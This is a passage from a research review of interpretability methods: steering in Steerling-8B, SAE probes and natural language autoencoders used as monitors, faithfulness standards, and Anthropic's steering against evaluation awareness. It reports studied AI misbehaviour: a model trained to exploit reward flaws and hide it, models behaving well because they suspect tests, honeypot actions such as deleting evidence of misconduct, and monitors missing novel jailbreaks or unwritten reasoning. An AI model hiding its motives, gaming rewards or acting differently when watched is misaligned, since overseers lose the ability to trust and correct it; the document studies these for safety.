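| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it lowered quality considerably. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was no better than prompting's on the earlier model. Madsen and colleagues don't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, and that score might also have improved. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, found a similar trade-off in a different test with 100 concepts, where steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

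Compared with the pretrained model, about four-fifths of the gain in concept score came from ordinary mid-training, while about nine-tenths of the gain in quality came from the steering practice. A shorter mid-training run without the practice had a concept score of 1.208 and a quality score of 0.989. Adding the practice raised them to 1.244 and 1.139.

The team also found that the trained model activated the target concept after a single injection. They give no new figure for the less frequent concepts, so it is unclear how many still fail to respond.

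### Can training on labels make them misleading?

A LessWrong post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the company trained the model on the signals people would use to inspect it. Some safety researchers call this "the most forbidden technique", because a model can learn to produce the expected signals while making its decisions through other computations. The labelled concepts might then look right without affecting those decisions.

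Each active concept adds a known amount to each logit, so removing it while keeping everything else fixed changes the logit by that amount. In this sense the concepts must have an effect, but so would any vector split off from h. The objection is about whether the model uses a concept as its name suggests, and the exact sum of contributions can't show that.

The steering losses do not rule out the problem that the post describes. One rewards a high activation and the other rewards the right words, but neither requires the activation to cause the words. The model could satisfy both by activating concept c and promoting the words through û or ε instead. The team also switched off the losses for concept detection, reconstruction and independence during the practice phases, so those losses did nothing to prevent this.

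There is some evidence that the labels fit. Guide Labs reports that 96.2% of the time, the model activates a concept more strongly on a passage that contains it than on one that doesn't. When a language model rated how well the names of labelled concepts match the tokens those concepts promote most, it gave the mid-trained model an average of 3.77 out of 5. This is better evidence than the detection result because no loss in pretraining directly rewarded the match, although the express loss later rewarded something similar. The names also seem reasonable. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated the library's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50.

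However, good performance doesn't guarantee accurate labels. During pretraining, the team often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels to limit leakage. In a smaller model, phasing out these replacements entirely reduced the match between concept names and tokens from about 3.7 to 2.6 without lowering benchmark performance. In Steerling-8B, the team phased them out during mid-training, and the match held up. But after instruction tuning, the measure of overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts rose from 1.546 to 2.863, so the labelled part became less distinct even as the Concept Contribution improved.

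Madsen and colleagues argue that interpreting a model only after training is worse. Probes can find information that the model doesn't use, and the features of a sparse autoencoder depend partly on its random starting point. Steerling-8B's list of concepts exists before training and stays the same for every version of the model, so people can check a concept against a definition that wasn't written to fit the result. This is an advantage over naming features afterwards, but it doesn't apply to the unlabelled concepts, which make up three-quarters of the total.

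Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability more carefully than the company's publicity does. Their definition requires the explanation to predict the effects of interventions, the interventions to resemble something in training, and the descriptions of the concepts to be accurate. The explained variables must account for a stated share of the prediction, and the developers must report the rest. They say they don't claim that people can understand the whole model. They also acknowledge that leakage could make a concept's name incomplete, for example if the "sports" concept also carried information about gender.

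Direct edits of the concept layer would test the concept names more fully, and the results so far are mixed. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports reducing harmful answers to a set of dangerous prompts from 80% to 29% by suppressing concepts and by copying in the activations that go with the reply "I cannot help with that". The copying is weak evidence for the names, because it could work even if every name were wrong. The company says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

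*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study from outside the company, replaced the model's concept activations with chosen values and concluded that such methods can't correct a model's errors. But it describes all 33,732 concepts as medical, when they also cover subjects such as law, technology and philosophy. The failure may therefore be due to the choice of concepts as well as the model.

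### The outside share of steering

Guide Labs has not reported how much of steering's effect passes through the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the error term. The Concept Contribution doesn't measure this, because it gives the concepts' share of a logit, not their share of the change that steering makes to it. Suppose the three terms of a logit are 7, 2 and 1 without steering, which gives a score of 0.90. If steering changes them to 7, 2 and 4, its whole effect has passed through the error term. The company's announcement therefore claims too much when it cites a contribution of over 84% as a reason to think that edits don't merely nudge "a side channel".

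This share would be unusually easy to measure in this model. A researcher could run the model on the same partly masked text with and without steering, then take the difference in each of the three terms. Nothing comes between the concept layer and the logits, so at any one position, all of steering's effect on the logits passes through these terms. Each logit is a simple sum of the three, so there is no interaction effect to divide among them.

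Suppose steering raises the logit of "landlord" by 5, with 1.5 coming from the target concept, 0.5 from other labelled concepts, 2 from unlabelled concepts and 1 from the error term. The outside share is 20% if every concept counts as named, 60% if only the labelled ones do, and 70% if the claim is that steering worked through the target concept. The same calculation works for the difference between two tokens' logits.

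Even a small share would leave the route through the earlier layers unexplained, because those layers have no named concepts. The respond loss trains them to turn an added direction into an active concept without constraining how they do so.

Researchers could also measure the share for a whole text. At each step, they would keep û and ε at their values from an unsteered run on the text so far and let only the labelled concepts respond. The same language model would then rate the resulting text. If the concept score stayed close to 1.247, the labelled concepts would be enough to produce the effect. If it fell towards the unsteered level, steering would depend mostly on parts of the model that had no names before training.

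## Monitors and text explanations that read only part of an activation

Unexplained parts of an activation can make a monitor fail, even though a monitor only reads activations and so has no effect on the model to divide between named features and an error term. The monitor may miss a problem because the evidence lies in a part of the activation it doesn't read, or it may raise a correct alarm under a label that gives the wrong reason. Both failures matter for interventions because teams use monitors to decide when to intervene and to check whether a correction has worked.

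### Where a probe finds its signal

The simplest monitor is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Developers usually fit the weights to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, using logistic regression.

Because x = x̂ + ε, the probe's score is also the sum of two parts:

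w·x = w·x̂ + w·ε

In the three-number example, a probe with weights (1, 0, 2) gives a score of 7. The reconstruction contributes 3 and the error term contributes 4. With a threshold of 5, the probe flags the input when given the full activation but misses it when given only the reconstruction.

To find which part of an activation carries a signal, researchers can train the same kind of probe separately on the full activation, the reconstruction and the error term, then compare the results on new examples. They often measure performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

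A probe can score high on the error term even when the dictionary contains the concept. Suppose a feature has strength 10 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The penalty in a classic SAE pushes strengths down, so the reconstruction might contain only 9, leaving 1 in the error term. Without noise, a probe on the error term would detect the concept perfectly, even though the SAE has the right feature. A low score on the reconstruction is better evidence that the dictionary is missing something. Even a high score on the reconstruction doesn't show that any single feature's label is right, because the probe can combine thousands of features with its own weights.

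The AI Safety Camp team that traced the error nodes in Gemma-2 2B also made this three-way comparison. They trained probes on statements such as "Alice: The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa" to detect simple properties, such as whether Alice is the speaker and whether the statement is true. They also probed for XOR combinations, such as whether exactly one of those two properties holds. They expected SAEs to leave such arbitrary combinations in the error term.

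The first results seemed to support this. Probes found the XOR combinations more easily in the error term than in the reconstruction, although they were very accurate on both. But probes on the error term also did better on the simple properties, and even outperformed probes on the full activation, which no theory about XOR would explain.

The cause was probably the training method. The team had used AdamW, a general-purpose algorithm that adjusts the weights gradually, with its default settings. AdamW seemed sensitive to the length of the input vector, and the error term was only about half as long as the full activation. When the team switched to logistic regression on a wider range of tasks, accuracy improved everywhere and the full activation gave the best results. The three-way comparison is therefore informative only if the probe is well tuned for each input, because otherwise a difference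 in scale can be mistaken for a difference in information.

### SAE features as monitors

A monitor that reads a few named features would be easier to understand than a probe with thousands of weights. It might also be more reliable, because it is less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players.

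For each task, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on the examples, ranked SAE features by how much their average strength at the last token differed between the two classes, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. The baselines were five ordinary methods that read the full activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. To imitate a practitioner, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the baselines alone and then from the baselines plus the SAE probes. They then compared the two picks on test data.

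With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test result. They also gave no meaningful average benefit with very little training data or very unequal classes. When the researchers mislabeled some training examples, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

An earlier study by Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues showed how much such a result can depend on the baseline.

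| What the SAE probe reads | What the baseline reads | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest strength over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of these did better in validation | The last token or a learned weighting of all tokens, whichever did better in validation | 8.7% |

Features also generalised poorly to new kinds of input. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French translations, and it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. A reader couldn't tell from its label, "mentions of living rooms", that it works mainly in English.

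Better reconstruction may not solve these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found only a slight upward trend in probing accuracy, which could be due to chance. They warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

The study doesn't establish why the SAE probes did worse. The error term may contain information useful for the task, or the dictionary may divide the information in a way that doesn't suit the task. A probe on the whole reconstruction helps distinguish these explanations because it isn't limited to a few features.

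Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such a probe in 2025 to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests contained a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as one that only asks the model to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

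A linear probe on the full activation was almost perfect, with an AUC of at least 0.999 even on the new kinds of request. A probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar kinds, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds. With an SAE also trained on chat conversations, the gap on the new kinds was 0.039. The 0.048 gap means that the reconstruction probe ranked about one pair of requests in 20 wrongly, compared with at most one in 1,000 for the full-activation probe.

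So the reconstruction kept enough information to recognise familiar attacks but not enough for a probe to recognise new ones equally well. The team did not train a probe on the error term, which would have shown whether that part generalises well alone. Splitting the full-activation probe's score on each new request into w·x̂ and w·ε would also help. If the error term contributed most on the requests that the reconstruction probe got wrong, that would be strong evidence that the SAE had discarded the signal.

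Probes on a few features did worse. A single feature couldn't fit the training data, and about 20 features could, but they were clearly less accurate on the new requests. The SAEs were still useful for checking the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such differences before training any probes, so the linear probe's excellent result owes something to the SAE. (Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with ordinary probes.)

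After these results, Smith and colleagues deprioritized research on improving SAEs. By December 2025, their team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks and towards methods they could test on practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

### Accurate alarms with wrong explanations

The claim that a monitor's alarms are accurate needs different evidence from the claim that the named feature is the reason the model acted as it did.

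Measuring a monitor's accuracy requires labelled examples that resemble its future inputs, and the feature's name is irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that recognised Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". AUC alone isn't enough, because it doesn't give the number of false alarms. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 111 false alarms for every harmful request it catches.

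Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Anyone who took the feature as a sign of how ChatGPT writes would have been misled, and trimming the final spaces might have been enough to stop it from working.

To show that a feature caused a model's behaviour, researchers have to change the feature while the model runs, keep the error term, and see whether the behaviour changes. Even a perfect probe can't replace this test, because a model can hold information that no later layer uses, like the first number in the patching illusion example.

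The difference matters especially when a team checks its own intervention. Suppose the team suppresses a "harmful intent" feature and then measures that feature's strength to see whether the correction worked. The reading will be low because the team set it, even if the model still gives harmful answers through the error term. A linear probe on the full activation at the same layer is hardly more independent, because subtracting one unit of the feature's direction d lowers the probe's score by w·d, where w is the probe's weight vector, whatever the later layers do. A monitor at a later layer is a better check, but the most direct check is whether the harmful answers have stopped.

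### Natural language autoencoders

SAE monitors can detect only the features in their dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Its method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), uses two modified copies of the model under study.

The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation x into a text description z of a few short paragraphs. Its input is a fixed prompt for a description, with x inserted in place of one token's embedding. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that x came from. It receives z but not the original input, and produces a reconstruction x̂.

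The researchers collect activations from a large body of text and train the verbaliser and reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. The reconstructor learns directly from this error, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

Training from scratch is unstable because the verbaliser has never received an activation and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read passages and write what a language model might be representing at the end of each one. They train both copies on these guesses before reinforcement learning begins. The fraction of variance explained is typically 0.3–0.4 after this training and reaches 0.6–0.8 in the finished NLAs.

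The rest, 20–40% of the variance, is again an error term. But an NLA can also have a gap that an SAE doesn't, because the reconstructor may extract information from the words that a human reader would miss, such as a code based on unusual phrasing. In some early runs without the initial training on Claude's guesses, the text became garbled while the reconstruction continued to improve. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished NLAs for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information survives a change of wording.

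NLAs helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, often before anything in the prompt suggested one. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are good evidence for the descriptions because they can be checked without the NLA.

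They also tried NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools. SAEs didn't help reliably. They had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them, perhaps because the researchers had trained them only on general text. The NLA was also trained only on general text, but its two copies of the model under investigation started with that model's weights and could draw on what it had learned.

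### A text monitor for evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to detect evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens from each response and had another model check them for references to testing. They flagged a response if any description contained such a reference. In one evaluation of destructive coding, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test, but this monitor flagged 16% of its responses. The monitor flagged fewer than 1% of responses in real conversations with users.

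Nobody can check these figures against the model's true beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed as expected. The rate rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in each one.

These tests support the claim that the monitor can compare one situation with another. They don't show that 16% is the true rate, and the researchers warn against reading it that way. The result depends on the number of tokens sampled, and in a test involving blackmail the monitor flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own written reasoning did. The tests also don't establish that the model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested. Establishing that would require changing the suspicion and watching the behaviour.

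### Steering with edited descriptions

NLAs can also turn an edited description into a steering vector. A researcher changes some words in the description z to get z′, passes both through the reconstructor R and takes the difference:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then scale Δ to a chosen fraction α of the activation's length and add it:

x′ = x + α‖x‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Since x still includes ε, this edit keeps the unreconstructed part of the activation, as the safer of the two standard SAE edits does.

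Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in that description. With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the answers were odd.

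They also replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction from the edited text, scaled to the original activation's length. This discards the residual ε, and it had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6.

The model still wrote the rhyme "rabbit" after the replacement removed the error term, so the word must have come from somewhere else, such as activations at other tokens or earlier layers. The two edits also differ in strength, because steering scales Δ to a chosen length while replacement uses the edited reconstruction without amplifying the change. To separate the effect of removing ε from that of changing the words, the researchers would also need to run the model on the unedited reconstruction, as in the baseline for SAE edits. On Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, replacement did consistently produce "mouse".

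Steering towards "mouse" might make that word more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment addresses this with a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions at the last token of the formula so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, then steered with the average difference only at that token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector of the same kind.

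This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, because the edit changed only the reward and contained no request for an odd number. But a random vector is an easy comparison, as it was for SAE errors, and a vector from an unrelated edit to the same description would be a stricter test. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

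Even a successful edit of this kind is only partly interpretable. People can read the words that changed, but Δ contains everything the reconstructor associates with that change. The paper doesn't report how much of the effect later passes through anything a description would mention, so the share that a description would miss is unknown.

### Training from false descriptions

Variance explained would measure the accuracy of the descriptions if good reconstruction required them to be true. In 2026, a team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested whether this is required by changing the guesses that NLAs start from. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Anthropic's released code.

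First, they added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. The verbaliser learned to repeat the sentence, but reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. When they instead had Claude express a love of Carthage throughout its guesses, the share of descriptions mentioning Carthage fell to 9% after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Training therefore removes material that takes up space without helping the reconstruction.

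They then asked Claude to write false guesses related to the text. A separate model judged how many of the NLA's claims about the text were true, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Starting guesses | Variance explained, before | Variance explained, after | True claims, before | True claims, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

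The two NLAs reached almost the same reconstruction quality, although one made about ten times as many true claims. An NLA can therefore explain 68% of an activation's variance with descriptions in which fewer than one claim in 100 is true. This is a much more serious problem than the missing 32%, because readers can't tell from the descriptions what even the reconstructed part contains.

This could happen in at least two ways. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that may be enough for most of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each guess, which describes the last token, reached 0.67. The false claims may also vary with the text in a regular way that the reconstructor can learn to decode. If texts about exercise always lead to descriptions of books about exercise, the false word "book" still carries information.

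The experiment used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup, and its ordinary NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's. When Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made claims about a text, 64% of those about its theme were true, compared with 28% for a named person or thing and 24% for other details. That NLA explained only 61% of the variance, less than either of the Qwen NLAs, which is further evidence that reconstruction quality and truthfulness are different.

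Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which are more likely to be true. They also found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to verify individual claims. All these checks concern claims about the input text. Claims about what the model intends may be more accurate or less accurate than those, and people can't check them by comparing them with the input.

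### The cost and use of text monitors

The compute an NLA needs limits how much of a model's activity it can cover. It generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training.

The need for such monitors has grown since then. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the written reasoning could miss more. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

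In the same December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly. An NLA could be one of these monitors if people investigate each alarm before acting on it, since a false description would then mostly waste their time. If the NLA were the main safeguard, nobody would notice a problem that its descriptions left out.

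## Which claims of transparency the evidence can support

Almost every method so far leaves part of the model unexplained, so whether an intervention counts as transparent depends on how much people are willing to leave unexplained. Some researchers insist on a complete explanation, while others accept any amount of unexplained residual as long as the results are predictable.

### The strict view

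Debot and Marra, who devised the Sidechannel Independence Score, call a prediction representation interpretable only if the model derives it exclusively from interpretable units of information. In their concept-based models, only the labelled concepts count as such units, because training tied them to a human meaning. This excludes side channels of any form.

Debot and Marra distinguish this from functional interpretability, which requires people to be able to understand the function that turns those units into a prediction. Linear layers, logical rules and small decision trees are the usual examples, although they accept that judging what people can understand is subjective. A model can have either property without the other. Suppose a side channel holds a single number that encodes the answer, and a linear layer copies it to the output. Anyone can understand this function, but the prediction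 doesn't depend on the concepts. If the side channel instead holds a meaningless constant and a large neural network computes the answer from the concepts, the prediction depends only on the concepts, but nobody can follow the computation.

The strict definition applies to predictions, which makes it a poor test of interventions. In the three-number example, the prediction doesn't meet the definition because part of it comes from the error term, but an edit to the first number works entirely through a named feature. The definition can also be too lenient, because a bottleneck model can meet it even when its concept estimates leak other information. Debot and Marra therefore assume that designers have already prevented leakage.

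They also treat the definition as a matter of degree. They describe models with a side channel as partially representation interpretable and leave users to decide what score is high enough to trust.

### The graded view

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, should not be treated as all-or-nothing. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Researchers had repeatedly used counterexamples to show that methods were unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect researchers to keep finding them, because an explanation is an approximation that loses information and so must differ from what the model does on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose measuring the degree of faithfulness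 for particular models and tasks, or for particular regions of the input space.

This argument is slightly too strong, because an explanation can leave things out and still be a fully correct answer to the question asked. For example, "Raising the first number by 2 raised the output by 2" omits most of the activation, but it's true. But the conclusion is hard to dispute for a whole language model.

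A degree of faithfulness is useful only with a threshold. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to say when a method is faithful enough for practical use, but they leave the formal definition to future work. The outside share provides a number for interventions, but no limit on how large that number may be. Someone demonstrating a steering method might accept an outside share of 40%, but an auditor certifying that a dangerous behaviour is gone probably shouldn't.

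Jacovi and Goldberg are much stricter about evidence. They argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model's reasoning wouldn't need one. Ratings of feature labels, by people or by another language model, therefore measure plausibility. They also say that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other, so Steerling-8B needs them as much as an ordinary model with an SAE does.

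### Matching interventions in the explanation and the model

Many of the faithfulness tests that Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is doubtful, because two networks can reach the same answers by different computations. *Causal Abstraction* proposes a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability that avoids this assumption by also comparing what happens when someone intervenes inside the model.

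The explanation here is an algorithm with its own variables, together with a map from the network's activations to those variables. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone claims that it first computes a + b and then adds c. A researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 0, then copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds a + b from the second run into the first. If the claim is right, the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

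The definition doesn't require the algorithm to account for everything in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a version in which some of the network's internal variables may correspond to nothing in the algorithm. It also compares only the network's top answer, so the unexplained variables can change the answers' probabilities as long as they never change which answer comes first. An explanation could pass this test perfectly even if error terms carried a large share of an intervention's effect on a logit.

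Sutter and colleagues mainly object that the test can be far too easy to pass. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as a rotation of the activation, but the definition doesn't require this. They prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every network matches every algorithm under fairly weak conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations at each layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables itself, and turn the result of a swap into an activation that produces the required answer. The explanation then describes a computation that the map performs as if the network performed it.

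In practice, too, flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy in language models with random weights, on a task where the model names who receives a gift. They also matched an algorithm for the task to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. So a map's simplicity seems to carry some information about what a network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

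Restricting the maps to linear ones is therefore an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence, which they consider strong, that some concepts are encoded non-linearly. Both may be right, because an activation can encode a concept that the model doesn't use as a variable. Neuroscientists disagree in a similar way about maps from brain activity to computational models, and some consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

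Makelov and colleagues' experiment with a random MLP suggests that linear maps can be too permissive in language models as well. A good match is much stronger evidence if researchers choose the type of map in advance, test the fitted map on swaps they didn't use to fit it, and show that the same type of map fails on a network with random weights.

### Predictable control without an explanation

On the pragmatic view, an intervention only needs to be reliable and predictable. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin for the about seventy years before anyone worked out how it reduces pain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved partly toward this view by December 2025, and Anthropic's did the same a year later, when it put near-term safety benefits ahead of complete explanations.

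This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use an edit, but not for deciding whether its explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that is supposed to highlight the words responsible for a model's answer. Instead, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust explanations that look sensible, so they get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights don't show what produced any of the answers.

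When an intervention successfully controls a model's behavior in tests, the results support predictions about similar inputs. A developer who wants shorter replies can test an edit on thousands of ordinary requests and may need nothing more. A safety team often wants to know how an edit will work in situations too rare, dangerous or unfamiliar to test directly. An accurate account of the mechanism would help because it could show which changes in the input would break the edit.

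### When an explanation may contain a black box

Biologists and neuroscientists also explain things before they know all the parts. The philosopher Carl Craver calls an incomplete description of a mechanism a mechanism sketch. The gaps are easy to overlook when people cover them with what he calls filler terms, such as "encode", "process" or "represent", which name an activity without describing how it happens.

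Craver accepts some filler terms. In "this gene codes for a protein", the term "codes for" is harmless because biologists can replace it with a detailed account. A filler term is also harmless if everyone treats it as a marker for future work. It becomes misleading when people forget that it stands for something unknown.

An error node in a circuit diagram shows where the explanation is incomplete. A similar gap is easier to miss in the sentence "the model represents the situation as a test and therefore behaves well", because "represents" and "therefore" both stand for steps that someone would have to find.

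Whether a gap matters also depends on the question. A mechanic can explain why a longer brake pedal gives more force without knowing the chemistry of the brake pads, because the pads are the same in both cases. Similarly, if an edit leaves the error terms unchanged all the way to the output, an explanation of its effect can treat them as fixed conditions. They still need to be reported, because an unchanged error term can determine the size of the effect, as it did when the output was x₁ × x₃. But if much of the effect passes through error terms that the edit changes, the explanation leaves out part of the process it is supposed to describe.

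A gap in an explanation is easier to accept if researchers have measured its inputs and outputs. In the verb-agreement experiments, those measurements let researchers make some predictions without knowing how the error terms encoded the information, though only for the kind of sentence they had studied.

### Four claims and their evidence

None of these standards settles the matter alone, partly because "this intervention is transparent" combines several claims. It's more useful to test them separately.

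| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The researchers know what they changed. | The exact edit, including its strength and its treatment of the error term, and tests of whether the label predicts when the feature is active and what changing it does |
| The effect went mainly through the named features. | Runs with the error terms held at their unedited values, using complete cuts at several layers |
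| No other path mattered. | Runs that block all the unnamed paths together, checks for self-repair and unnatural activations, and results for individual inputs |
| The same will hold on new inputs. | The same measurements on other kinds of input, chosen before seeing the results, and a deliberate search for failures |

Knowing what an intervention changed can mean knowing which numbers someone added or knowing what concept those numbers represent. The numbers are nearly always available, but showing that they represent a particular concept takes separate evidence, and a convincing label isn't enough.

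Researchers can test the claim that the effect went mainly through named features by estimating the share that went outside them. They need to set a threshold for "mainly", and the estimate should meet it however they count the interaction between the named features and the residual.

It's much harder to show that no other path mattered. A low average effect through other paths can't show this, because those effects may cancel out or occur on only a few inputs. Suppose 1% of the effect flows outside the named features on 99 out of 100 inputs, and 100% does on the remaining one, with equally large total effects. The average outside share is about 2%, but the named features explain nothing on that one input. If the exceptions are jailbreaks, they are the inputs a safety team cares about most. Such exceptions are plausible, since the scrambled malware request to Claude 3.5 Haiku produced a graph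 that was almost entirely error nodes at the scrambled words.

Testing more inputs helps, but it can't rule out rare cases with a large outside share. If researchers test 1,000 random inputs and find none, they can be 95% confident that such cases make up less than about 0.3% of inputs, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A service with a million requests a day could still have up to about 3,000 of them daily. The 0.3% limit also assumes that future requests resemble the test inputs, which attackers will try to prevent. Following Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion to measure faithfulness in separate regions of the input space, a team could report the outside share separately for jailbreaks, foreign languages and long agentic tasks.

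### Steering against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report released with the model in September 2025, contains a good case for applying these claims. The model often said it suspected it was being tested, and it behaved well in those tests. Anthropic wanted to know how much of the good behaviour depended on this suspicion, including when the model didn't express it.

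The researchers picked 14 directions that seemed related to being tested. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. Most of the test scenarios tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

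| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing much less often. Steering against ten random SAE features of the same length reduced these mentions less and caused no misaligned actions.

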